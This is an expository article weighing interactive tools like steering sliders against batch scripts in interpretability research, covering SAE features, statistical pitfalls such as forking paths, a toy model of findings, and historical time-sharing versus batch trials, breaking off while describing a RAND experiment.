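# Do interactive tools speed discovery in interpretability research?

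## What interactive and batch analysis mean in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what information an AI model holds while it processes text and which internal steps lead to its answer. To do this, they analyze numbers from inside the model, often millions for one short passage, which nobody can read without software. In interactive analysis, a researcher might type a sentence into a web page, see which parts of the model respond, drag a slider to make one part respond more strongly, and read how the output changes. In batch analysis, the researcher decides beforehand what to measure, runs a script on thousands of sentences, and looks at the results afterwards.

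An interactive tool is software that lets the user change an input or a setting, see the result within seconds, and use it to choose the next step. In a batch analysis, the researcher specifies the analysis in advance, runs it over many cases without intervening, and reads the results when it has finished. The question is whether interactive tools lead to more true findings per hour of work, or mainly feel productive.

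Whether interactive tools speed discovery matters because interfaces take time to build and maintain, and the people who build them could be running experiments instead. Yet few researchers have tested such a tool against a non-interactive way of doing the same job. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching non-experts how language models work, compares it with another interactive tool that differs only in content, so the comparison can't measure the effect of interactivity. Weak evaluation is also a problem beyond interfaces. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that papers often report carefully selected examples and leave out comparisons with simple alternatives, and that current practice rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful". Under those conditions, a tool that made persuasive explanations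 easier to produce would look like a success even if the explanations were false.

### Activations, features and the ways to test them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model revises these lists, and after the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers at one layer for one piece of input. A single number in a list is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts.

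Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that appear to represent a concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "dog", from which a model may extract features such as "animal" and "pet". Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the presence of the concept and that the feature causally affect how the model expresses it.

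A common way to find candidates is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on this kind of research, gives the form compactly. If h is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, each z says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token nearly all the z's are zero. The SAE does not supply names. A person, or another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, and the label is then a hypothesis that somebody ought to test.

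Activation steering is one such test. While the model runs, the researcher adds some amount of the feature's direction to the activations:

new activation = old activation + strength × feature direction

A positive strength pushes the model toward what the feature represents, and a negative one pushes it away. In a live interface, the user sets the strength with a slider. If the text changes as expected from the feature's label, that is evidence of causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not explain the mechanism, because the push may disturb several features at once or produce the expected behavior by a route the model does not normally use.

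Activation patching tests causes by copying activations instead of adding to them. Rai and colleagues describe three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt "The capital city of France is" and it predicts "Paris". In the corrupt run, the prompt is about Italy instead and the model predicts "Rome". The third run uses the Italy prompt again but replaces one component's activation with its value from the clean run. If "Paris" becomes much more likely, that component matters to the answer. A thorough search repeats this for every component, which is tedious by hand but easy to script.

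An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, builds the graph from a more readable substitute for part of the model, and its authors also developed visualization tools. When Anthropic (2025) released the code, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia, it described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps. The substitute is only an approximation, and Barez and colleagues note that a graph can have so many nodes and links that someone must prune or group them before it makes sense. A good display is probably easiest to justify here, because most readers would struggle to follow a long table of links.

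### One feature, studied live and in batch

Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose most active texts all concern the sea, and suspects that the feature stands for the sea.

In the live version, she opens a page for the feature and asks the model for a soup recipe. With the slider at zero, the model writes about onions. When she raises it, the model describes a cook in a ship's galley, and near the top of the range it just repeats the word "deck". She then tries a letter to a landlord and a geometry problem. After twenty minutes she has read perhaps forty outputs and notices that they are full of crews and harbors but hardly mention water. She wonders whether the feature stands for ships. To check, she asks about whales, and she has a first indication within a minute.

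In the batch version, she writes a script that steers the feature at eight strengths on each of 500 prompts, producing 4,000 outputs. The script then repeats the process with ten random directions of the same size in place of the feature, producing another 40,000. A scoring rule, perhaps a word list or a second language model, marks each output for maritime content. She gets the rate of maritime content at each strength, with a margin of error, and can compare it with the rates for the random directions.

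The live session gives her little idea of how often the effect occurs. If it appears on ten prompts out of ten, the true rate could still be as low as about 74 percent, since an effect with that rate would appear ten times in a row about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it appears on 500 out of 500, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 99.4 percent. The calculation assumes random prompts, but in the live session she picked them one by one after seeing what the earlier ones did, so her ten successes are weaker evidence than the 74 percent figure suggests.

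She also has no controls, which are very important in steering. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that language models adopt, notes that almost any sufficiently large push produces some visible change. The study steered with 50 random directions per layer and classified their effects in the same way as those of real features. Depending on the layer, 69 to 85 percent of the random directions had no distinct effect, against 21 to 26 percent of the real features. The real features therefore differed from noise, but a fair minority of random directions also seemed to have a distinct effect, and someone who found one of those on a slider page could easily have named it as if it were a real feature.

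A random direction is not a neutral baseline either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models anticipate events in a story, reports a batch experiment with 2,400 outputs, covering 100 random seeds, four conditions and six strengths. At two of the higher strengths, its random direction lowered the main outcome by about 7 and 8 percentage points. The intended directions still moved the outcome much further, by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. At a weaker setting, the effect looked real in both directions but narrowly missed the study's threshold after correction for the number of comparisons. A person adjusting a slider usually hasn't kept the count that this correction requires. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) adds a second kind of control, the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, because an arbitrary direction may lie far from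 any activation the model normally produces and disrupt the model for that reason alone.

The batch version can still mislead if the researcher asks a bad question. If a feature stands for ships, a word list that includes "sailor" and "harbor" will give it a high score for the sea, and the researcher will mislabel it even though the margin of error is narrow. The researcher also has to choose eight sensible steering strengths before running the script. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, went up to 1,000 on one model and only to 10 on another because the models' activations differ that much in size. A few minutes with a slider is a good way to find the range.

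Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study is the nearest real counterpart to the example. They point out that in the standard check, researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active, label it, and then steer that one feature at one typical strength. They call this one cell of a grid, in which the strength varies along one side and the thing steered (one feature, several together, or a random direction) along the other. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, had been labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on texts in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered it at five strengths, with 96 outputs at each. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the outputs contained a disclaimer. Steering the feature strongly downward cut that to 3.1 percent, so someone who tested only that direction would have had no reason to doubt the label. But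 steering it upward also cut the rate, to 34.4 percent and then to zero, and at the middle setting the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

The automatic check for broken text reported no failures at that middle setting, but only 12 of the 96 outputs were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Anyone reading the outputs would have noticed the repetition. A second model showed a cleaner switch, with fluent text on both sides, but a screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent case. The paper's explanation is that the Qwen text is already degraded at the strengths where its style changes.

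Another of their results would be hard to find with a slider that adjusts one feature at a time. Suppressing any one of three features left recipes and instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe, with placeholder codes in place of the ingredients. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

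Batch analysis isn't inherently more thorough than interactive analysis. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sampled 300 features from each SAE, more than anyone would by hand, but steered each candidate on only three prompts at a single strength. A person using a slider can try more strengths, but on fewer features. That person also has to choose which features to inspect, and *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for finding faulty feature explanations, observes that existing pages offer little guidance on choosing among thousands.

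### What the word "interactive" bundles together

*A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026) notes that data visualization researchers have found the term "interaction" ambiguous. It cites a definition by Dimara and Perin that requires only a person with some purpose concerning the data, an action, and a response from the interface. That would cover almost any software. To study research speed, it helps to distinguish four properties that a slider page happens to combine.

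Low latency is a short delay between the user's action and the system's response. *Progressive Analytics* (2016), a paper on software for exploring data, gives the usual limits: a response within 0.1 second feels instantaneous, one second is about the limit for an unbroken train of thought, and ten seconds is about the limit for attention. It treats 0.1 second as essential while the user is dragging something. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (2018) suggests that people may cope with two or three seconds, perhaps more, for some analyses. Steering usually requires this longer limit, since the model must write a passage before anyone can read it.

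Direct manipulation means acting on a visible object, such as dragging a folder across a screen, and seeing the effect at once. *Investigating Direct Manipulation of Graphical Encodings as a Method for User Interaction* (2019) counts sliders as instruments that stand between the user and the object, so a steering slider is one step removed from direct manipulation. Visual display means presenting results as pictures, which a report from an overnight run can also do. The last feature is the freedom to choose the next step after seeing the latest result, which batch researchers have only between runs.

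| Way of working | Result within seconds | Dragging instead of coding | Visual display | Next step chosen after each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider page for one feature | usually | yes | yes | yes |
| Steering commands typed one at a time | usually | no | no | yes |
| Notebook | depends on the code | rarely | often | yes |
| Overnight batch run with charts | no | no | yes | only between runs |

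A notebook, a document in which the user runs blocks of code one by one and sees the output beneath each, falls between interactive and batch analysis because it can contain both a two-second steering test and a six-hour sweep. *Key attributes of a modern statistical computing tool* (2016) recommends direct manipulation over editing a script ("the more direct the manipulation, the better"), but the reason it gives is that users become more engaged and playful.

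If most of the benefit of interactive tools comes from short delays, a laboratory can get it by speeding up its scripts, without building an interface. If the benefit comes from choosing each step freely, a notebook is enough. Only a gain from dragging or from the display itself would justify building a polished page. A study that compares a slider page with an overnight script cannot separate these sources of benefit.

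### Trials, insights, true findings and the feeling of progress

"Faster discovery" could also mean running more trials, where a trial is one prompt at one setting, or letting a researcher change her mind more times per hour. In the example, the script runs far more trials, with 4,000 outputs for the feature against forty with the slider, but the slider lets the researcher change her mind more often.

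More trials don't necessarily yield more insights. In user studies, an insight is a separate observation about the data that a participant reports, whether or not it is true. True findings are the insights that survive checking. Suppose an hour with a live tool yields twelve insights, six of them false, and an hour of batch work yields seven, one of them false. Both produce six true findings. The live tool does better on the number of insights, but batch work does better on the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, at 14 percent compared with 50 percent.

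The feeling of progress is the easiest of the four to measure, and studies tend to measure it. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, report that participants clearly preferred interactive, explorable interfaces to static displays. That preference is useful to know when designing a tool, but it doesn't measure how much participants got right. The two can diverge. *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?* (2021) cites one experiment in which added interaction raised engagement and another, on displays of uncertainty, in which participants were faster and more accurate with the static version. Both tools in *PatchLens* are interactive, but its design does compare what participants understood with what they thought they understood.

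The invented hour above also leaves out the time it takes to find out which six of the twelve insights are false, and that time should be counted too.

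## Theoretical reasons to expect a gain or a loss

The oldest argument for interactive computing is that researchers often can't write down their question in advance. In 1960 most computer users handed over a finished program and came back later for the results. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, pointed out that such a program can branch on intermediate results only if the programmer has foreseen every branch, and many problems are hard to think through that far ahead. He expected people to solve these problems faster by "intuitively guided trial-and-error", with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning. He expected that they would need the computer's help even to formulate other problems.

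The steering example has this form, because each step from the sea to ships to whales depended on the one before. Suppose a question takes six such steps. At two minutes a step, a live session takes twelve minutes, while a researcher who runs one script a night needs six days. She could instead run every path at once. Three options at each step give 3⁶ = 729 paths, which is a modest overnight job, and ten options give a million. Often, though, the main obstacle is that she can't include "ships" among the options until she has thought of ships, however much computing power she has.

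Licklider also had some data, though only on himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. If a machine had taken over all of that 85 percent, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in the same hours (1/0.15 ≈ 6.7). A batch program can plot graphs too, so much of that gain would come from any computer. Interactivity adds something because, as Licklider observed, the operations come in "unforeseen and continually changing sequences".

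Neel Nanda makes a similar argument for interpretability research, his own field. In *My research process*, Nanda (2025) defines a feedback loop as the process of getting from an idea for an experiment to its results. He argues that researchers usually start a project confused and need many results before they understand the problem. They can't run these loops in parallel, so each one should be as short as possible. He counts short loops among the big advantages of interpretability over other kinds of machine learning research. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he describes an exploration stage in which researchers often don't yet know the right questions, a point Licklider also made.

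However, researchers can follow all of Nanda's practical advice without a slider. He recommends working in notebooks, trying code on the smallest available model first, and keeping results in a plain table that can be plotted in any way. He prefers flexible tools even when they are less efficient for any one experiment. This advice supports short waits and a free choice of the next step, but it counts somewhat against a polished page that offers only the experiments its designers thought of.

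Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who coined the term "direct manipulation" in the early 1980s, made the case for dragging instead of typing. He argued that actions should be quick and easy to reverse. People should be more willing to experiment when they can easily undo mistakes, and dragging means they don't have to remember commands. An interpretability researcher who already writes code gains less from this, since a steering command may be a single line.

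The statistician John Tukey, who introduced the term "exploratory data analysis", favored human involvement but thought there could be too much of it. Tukey (1980), in *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, compared exploration to detective work. A good detective finds many clues, some of them misleading, and Tukey judged exploratory tools by the same standard. The hypothetical hour that yielded twelve insights, six of them false, would therefore count as a success, provided that somebody then checks the insights. But Tukey did not think analysts should have to specify every step, or that a software package should do the whole analysis without them. He expected the right interval between human interventions to grow slowly over the decades, and thought that at any date people could step in too often or too rarely.

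### Concepts learned from an interface

Another argument for interactive tools, which doesn't depend on speed, is that they can give people new concepts to think with. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes this from handing a problem to a computer. Its main example is a tool for designing fonts. The tool's neural network learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe the image of a letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. To find a "bolding vector", the tool averages those 40 numbers over some bold fonts and subtracts their average over some non-bold ones. Adding a little of this vector to another font makes it bolder, and activation steering uses the same arithmetic.

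When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it also lowers the crossbar, which keeps the enclosed space open and the letter legible. Many professional fonts have this property, but it isn't obvious to a beginner. Carter and Nielsen argue that people who use such operations learn to think in terms of them. If that holds for interpretability, a researcher who has spent a week steering features with a slider will also write better scripts afterwards. A study that compared her hours using the slider with her hours writing scripts would then count a gain from the slider as a gain from the scripts.

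Carter and Nielsen offer examples rather than measurements, and they admit that it is subjective and difficult to measure whether a tool helps people think in new ways. They also suspect that the best interfaces seem strange at first. Physicists found Julian Schwinger's algebra easier than Richard Feynman's diagrams, and only later realized that the diagrams were more powerful. If interfaces are like that, an hour-long user study would miss most of the benefit, and a study that found no benefit would do little to refute the claim that these tools help people think in new ways.

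People can learn a wrong concept as easily as a right one. Carter and Nielsen mention a "smile" vector that also made pictures of faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training data. A feature that mixes two concepts would similarly mislead a researcher who adjusts it with a slider, and the vivid effect might make her more confident in the wrong label.

### Cheap trials and forking paths

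Licklider conceded that having to plan ahead is sometimes no great disadvantage, and repeated the common remark that programming disciplines thought. He also noticed that clerical effort had determined, to an embarrassing degree, which ideas he attempted. When trials take almost no effort, researchers will try ideas for which they would never have written a script. Some of these will be good ideas that used to take too much work, but the average quality of the ideas tried may well drop. Experiments can settle whether people plan less when the computer answers faster.

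Choosing each comparison after seeing the last one also creates a statistical problem, even if all the ideas are sensible. If there are no real effects and each test has a 5 percent false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 40 percent with ten independent comparisons (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) and 87 percent with forty. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how many comparisons the researcher made.

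Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one analysis and chose the hypothesis beforehand. If the details of the analysis depend on the data, different data would have led her to a different comparison, and the comparisons she would have made also count towards the total. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* quotes their explanation that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones.

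A researcher steering a model can count many different outcomes as confirmation. Suppose she suspects that a feature represents ships, raises its slider and reads the soup recipe the model writes. She sees a sailor and takes it as confirmation, but she would also have accepted a galley or a sudden storm. If each of the three turns up by chance 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, her chance of a false confirmation is about 14 percent, even though she read only one output and wasn't fishing for a result.

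Pu and Kay (2018), in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, apply the argument to interactive charts. One of their examples is TimeSearcher, which Shneiderman helped to create. An analyst can use it to run possibly hundreds of queries on a dataset in seconds, with no statistical correction. Pu and Kay say that publishing such tools for drawing general conclusions amounts to endorsing "p-hacking machines" (p-hacking means trying analyses until one looks statistically significant). They don't object to HomeFinder, another of Shneiderman's tools, because its users are each looking for a particular house, not drawing conclusions about houses in general.

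Interpretability research involves both searching for a single example and generalizing from examples. A researcher who needs one prompt on which a model reveals a hidden instruction is searching, and her failed attempts only take time. If she wants to say what a feature represents, she is generalizing. Nanda makes nearly the same distinction. He advises researchers who test a hypothesis with case studies to sample the cases at random, because it is easy to cherry-pick unintentionally, but he makes an exception for the claim that at least one example of something exists.

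Using scripts doesn't remove the problem of forking paths, where analysis choices depend on the data. A researcher who looks over a sweep of 10,000 features and then picks a scoring rule has at least as many choices as someone using a slider. The problem also extends beyond formal tests. Gelman (2025) argues in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking models, and by that reasoning, so is glancing at a steered output. The practical difference between scripts and interactive tools is that a saved script shows what the researcher ran.

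Software could keep a similar record of a live session. Pu and Kay describe a system that gives the analyst an error budget, deducts from it as she tests hypotheses, and displays what remains. They also imagine a system that shrinks apparent differences toward the average, slightly for the first variables an analyst looks at and more for each later one. They reason that experts might look first where they have the best grounds to expect a difference.

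A more familiar remedy is to repeat the test on new data. Pu and Kay note that fresh data can be hard to obtain, and that setting some aside leaves less to explore. Interpretability researchers can usually get new data more easily, by running the model on another 500 prompts the same evening. A researcher can explore freely with a slider, write down what she thinks she has found, and then test it with a script on prompts she has never seen. Tukey called this kind of analysis on unexplored data "confirmatory."

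Researchers still disagree about how much damage a false belief does before that test. Nanda thinks researchers can safely believe false things for a while during exploration, since anyone who quickly gets a lot of varied information will notice the problem. Pu and Kay would rather prevent false discoveries than correct them later. They cite research on people's tendency to keep an impression after the evidence for it has been discredited, and an experiment in which most of the insights from free exploration were false. Nanda's advice applies only to researchers who reflexively try to falsify whatever they come to believe. But he also says that insufficient skepticism just feels like doing research, and estimates that it makes at least half of papers basically useless. If he is right, many researchers don't meet his condition.

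### A model of trials and true findings

A simple model shows how more trials trade off against worse ones. Let T be the length of a session, h the thinking time per trial and w the waiting time. The number of trials is

n = T / (h + w)

In a two-hour session (7,200 seconds), a researcher who spends 120 seconds thinking (h) and 60 seconds waiting (w) per trial can run n = 7,200/180 = 40 trials. Cutting the wait to one second raises n to 7,200/121, or about 60. Removing the wait entirely can multiply the number of trials by at most (h + w)/h, which is 1.5 here and would be 6 if the wait were ten minutes. Going from one second to a tenth of a second adds less than 1 percent, so that reduction matters only when the thinking time is also very short. For example, a user who drags a slider to find a sensible range may think for half a second between movements, and the same reduction gives her 2.5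 times as many trials.

Now let p be the share of tried hypotheses that are true. Assume that a trial detects a true effect 80 percent of the time (its power) and reports a nonexistent one 5 percent of the time. Then

true findings = 0.8 × p × n

false findings = 0.05 × (1 − p) × n

With p = 0.10, the 40 slow trials give 3.2 true findings and 1.8 false ones. If the hypotheses stay equally good, 60 fast trials give 4.8 and 2.7. The false discovery rate stays at 36 percent, so speed alone does not make the findings less reliable. But if haste halves p, the 60 fast trials give only 2.4 true findings and 2.85 false ones. A fall in p of about a third, to 0.067, would cancel the gain in true findings from the extra trials.

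Researchers probably also think less before each trial when waits are short. Suppose a researcher thinks for 30 seconds instead of 120, and p halves as a result. With one-second waits, she fits in 232 trials and gets 9.3 true findings and 11 false ones. She would get nearly twice as many true findings as with 120 seconds of thought and the same waits, but four times as many false ones. With a 60-second wait, both thinking times would yield 3.2 true findings, and with a longer wait, thinking for 120 seconds would yield more. Planning less when trials are quick can therefore be sensible, at least for someone who only counts true findings.

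The last column of the table includes the time needed to check the findings, assuming she checks every one, spends ten minutes on each and makes no mistakes.

| Two-hour session | Thinking + waiting per trial | p | Trials | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate | True findings per hour, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 120 s + 60 s | 0.10 | 40 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 36% | 1.1 |
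| Fast, equally good hypotheses | 120 s + 1 s | 0.10 | 60 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Fast, worse hypotheses | 120 s + 1 s | 0.05 | 60 | 2.4 | 2.85 | 54% | 0.8 |
| Fast, worse hypotheses, less thinking | 30 s + 1 s | 0.05 | 232 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 54% | 1.7 |
| Fast, better hypotheses | 120 s + 1 s | 0.15 | 60 | 7.2 | 2.55 | 26% | 2.0 |

If each check takes ten minutes, the session with 30 seconds of thinking still does slightly better than the careful fast one. The careful session does better once a check takes more than about 19 minutes. A fast way to confirm findings in bulk therefore makes quick, sloppy exploration more worthwhile.

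Forking paths raise the 5 percent error rate but don't change p. If the researcher would have accepted any of three outcomes as a finding on each trial, the rate rises to 14 percent, and the expected number of false findings from the 60 fast trials at p = 0.10 rises from 2.7 to 7.7.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is learning. It treats p as fixed during a session, but Licklider and Nanda favor quick trials because each result helps the researcher choose the next hypothesis. If learning raises the average p from 0.10 to 0.15, the fast session yields 7.2 true findings, more than twice as many as the slow one, and its false discovery rate falls to 26 percent. But if an early finding is false and the researcher builds her next ten hypotheses on it, p drops, and a faster tool lets her pursue the mistake further.

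Another assumption in the model is that she does nothing useful while she waits. If she could plan the next trial during the 60-second wait, each trial would take only the 120 seconds of thinking. She would fit in 60 trials with the slow tool, and the fast tool would give her no advantage. She can plan ahead like this when the next trial doesn't depend on the result she is waiting for, so a short wait helps most in the step-by-step exploration that Nanda describes and least when she is working through a list of trials.

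Finally, the model overstates the benefit of live sessions by giving every trial the same power and error rate. A live trial may consist of the researcher reading one passage, without the many prompts and controls of a batch trial. If reading one passage detects a true effect only half the time and gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time, then at p = 0.10 the 60 fast trials would give 3.0 true findings and 10.8 false ones. That is fewer true findings and more false ones than 40 slow trials would give at the original rates.

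## Experiments comparing interactive computing with batch processing

In the 1960s, computing centers had to choose between batch processing and time-sharing. A time-sharing computer switched between users so quickly that each could type a command at a terminal and see the reply as if no one else were using the machine. Time-sharing needed more expensive equipment, but its supporters expected it to save enough programmer time to pay for itself. Critics thought programmers would become lazy and careless, which in the model above means that p, the share of tried ideas that are right, would fall. Several groups ran controlled trials to find out who was right.

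### Debugging with and without a two-hour wait

Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, reported two of the earliest trials, both at the System Development Corporation, a contractor with its own time-sharing system. In the first, which Grant and Sackman ran, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Six debugged the algebra program online and the maze program offline, and the other six did the reverse. This Latin square design let each programmer work both ways without repeating a problem. Grant and Sackman had to simulate the offline system by having a member of staff run programs from the programmers' written instructions, with a two-hour turnaround.

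The algebra program took an average of 34.5 hours to debug online and 50.2 hours offline. The maze program took 4.0 hours online and 12.3 offline. Programmers used 28 percent less computer time offline on one problem and 17 percent less on the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The hours include time spent waiting. The 8.3-hour gap on the maze program equals about four two-hour waits, so the delay alone could explain it. The statistical evidence is also fragile, because a plain analysis of the hours found no significant difference between online and offline work. The difference was significant at the 10 percent level after a square-root transformation, and at the 2.5 percent level after also adjusting for coding skill. Each step is defensible, and the paper reports all three analyses, but Gelman and Loken's warning about choices that depend on the data applies here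 as much as to an interactive session with a slider.

Differences between programmers were far larger than differences between systems. Across both groups, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The slowest must have worked offline, because the online group's standard deviation is too small for that group to include a time of 170 hours. The other five offline programmers averaged about 26 hours ((6 × 50.2 − 170)/5), less than the online group's average of 34.5. Dropping the slowest person from only one group would be unfair, but the calculation shows how much one programmer could change the result.

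Such variation makes small effects very hard to detect. The standard deviation of the experienced programmers' scores was typically 82 percent of the mean. At that level, a study that put different people in each condition would need about 270 in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference in average hours (16 × (0.82/0.20)² ≈ 270). A study needs fewer people if each works in both conditions, but twelve is still very few.

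The second trial, by Erikson, had nine trainees and much shorter waits. In the noninteractive condition, they had to quit after every attempt to run their program and log in again, typically a few minutes later. A sorting program averaged 0.7 hours interactively and 4.7 noninteractively, and a puzzle about cubes averaged 9.2 and 13.6. These gaps were much larger than the waiting time. Sackman and colleagues suggest that trainees who could work without interruption didn't have to "warm up" and recall the problem each time. If so, a short break delays the work by more than its own length. But the difference in hours was significant only at the 13 percent level, so the trial supports this hypothesis only weakly.

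In *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, published directly after Grant and Sackman's account of their experiment, the computer scientist Butler Lampson objected that their online system was a poor example of its kind. A programmer who changed one line of source code had to recompile the whole program, which took 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal for the algebra program. On better systems, the same change took about 10 seconds. An interactive tool is supposed to respond within seconds, so Grant and Sackman's online condition was only partly interactive. Lampson remarked that it often looked to its users like an offline system with a short wait.

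More broadly, he argued that data from one machine, language and operating system may have no direct relationship to results on another, even if people call both systems "time-sharing". Similarly, we could not learn much about a fast, flexible steering tool from a trial of one that takes half a minute to generate text or lets users adjust only one feature.

### Ten studies with conflicting results

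Gold soon ran another comparison at MIT, which *Time-sharing and batch-processing* describes. It concerned people who use a computer to solve a problem and have no interest in programming for its own sake. Time-sharing and batch processing cost the same to use, but the time-sharing users performed much better. Their work might also have cost less if they had stopped once they matched the batch users. Gold measured the quality of the solutions, whereas Grant and Sackman had measured the time needed to reach a fixed standard.

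Smith compared two kinds of batch processing in an introductory programming course, one with a wait of a few hours and an "instant" one with a wait of a few minutes. This design comes closer to isolating latency because students in both conditions submitted complete jobs. *A comparison of batch processing and instant turnaround* reports evidence favoring the shorter wait, with the caveat that students earned bonus points for finishing a problem in fewer than a set number of runs. That rule influenced the results, and it rewarded students for avoiding the quick trials that a short wait allows.

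The largest trial took place at the US Air Force Academy, where 415 cadets worked on twelve standard problems using the same computer and language. Sackman (1973), in *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science*, reports that cadets took equally long from start to finish in both modes but needed fewer computer runs with batch. Beginners found batch easier for well-defined problems, while time-sharing was better for more skilled users on open-ended ones. The cadets preferred time-sharing.

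Sackman also collected the results of ten studies in a table. *Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975), an evaluation for the US Army, reprinted it. The table includes the trials above, two Air Force pilot studies, and experiments by Adams and Cohen, by Frye and Pack, and by Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig. Each cell below shows which mode did better. A ratio of 1.2:1 means the other mode took 1.2 times as much.

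| Study | Fewer hours of work | Less computer time | Lower cost | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force pilot, 1968 | time-sharing, 1.2:1 | batch, 1.7:1 | about equal | about equal |
| Air Force pilot, 1969 | batch, 1.2:1 | batch, 1.8:1 | batch | about equal |
| Air Force main trial, 1969 | batch, 1.1:1 | batch, 1.9:1 | batch | time-sharing |
| Adams and Cohen, 1969 | about equal | batch, 3.8:1 | batch, 6.7:1 | batch |
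| Erikson, 1966 | time-sharing, 1.9:1 | time-sharing, 3.4:1 | time-sharing | time-sharing |
| Frye and Pack, 1969 | not reported | batch, 3.8:1 | batch, 3.3:1 | time-sharing |
| Gold, 1967 | time-sharing, 1.2:1 | batch, 5.7:1 | about equal | time-sharing |
| Grant and Sackman, 1967 | time-sharing, 1.6:1 | batch, 1.4:1 | about equal | time-sharing |
| Schatzoff, Tsao and Wiig, 1967 | batch, 2.1:1 | time-sharing, 1.1:1 | batch, 1.5:1 | not reported |
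| Smith, 1967 | instant, 1.2:1 | batch, 1.5:1 | about equal | instant |

Of the nine studies that reported working hours, five favored time-sharing, three favored batch and one found no difference. The median ratio was 1.2 to 1 in favor of time-sharing, a modest gain considering that batch users in some of these studies waited hours for each result. Batch used less computer time in eight of ten studies. Computer time is probably the measure that matters least to someone steering a small model today, since their own time is likely to cost more than the machine's.

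Users preferred the quicker system in six of the nine studies that asked. The Air Force main trial, the largest, was the only one in which they preferred it even though batch was at least as good on both hours and cost. Frye and Pack's users preferred time-sharing although it cost over three times as much, but without figures for hours we can't tell whether it saved them time. Adams and Cohen's users preferred batch, which was much cheaper and took them no longer. Users often preferred a system that had a real advantage, but the exceptions are serious enough that a tool's popularity can't replace measurement.

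Reaser and Carrow had doubts about the whole set of experiments because all the programs were small academic exercises. They studied 51 ordinary programming jobs at the Army's Computer Systems Command in 1974. Programmers did 24 of the jobs in batch and 27 with a time-sharing system. Batch jobs took 0.94 hours and cost $11.95 per line of code, while time-sharing jobs took 0.46 hours and cost $7.52. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level. Some programmers picked the mode to suit the job, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in difficulty.

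In batch mode, programmers spent almost 16 percent of their time on things like walking to and from the computer center. A modern researcher submits an overnight run from her desk, so that part of time-sharing's advantage no longer exists, but excluding that time would only lower the batch figure to about 0.79 hours per line. The time-sharing system occasionally took several minutes to execute a command. Programmers usually edited their code at the terminal and then ran it as a background job so that they could use the terminal for something else. They made little use of the interactive debugger. The more productive method was in practice a mixture of interactive editing and batch execution, much like writing a script in a notebook and leaving it to run.

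### Pauses that improved solutions

Gold had also suggested that people might solve problems better if the computer shut them out for a while after each result, because they would think more about strategy. Boehm (1970), in *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology*, describes a test of this idea at RAND, a research institute in California. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, had two hours to place three emergency hospitals on a map and write rules for when ambulances should use the freeways. They tried to minimize the average response time, which the computer calculated for each plan they entered.

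The experiment had five groups of about four people. The first had free access to the computer. After each result, the program locked the second group out for five minutes, the third for eight minutes, and the fourth for a varying time that averaged five minutes. The last group had free access but was told to stay away from the computer as much as possible.

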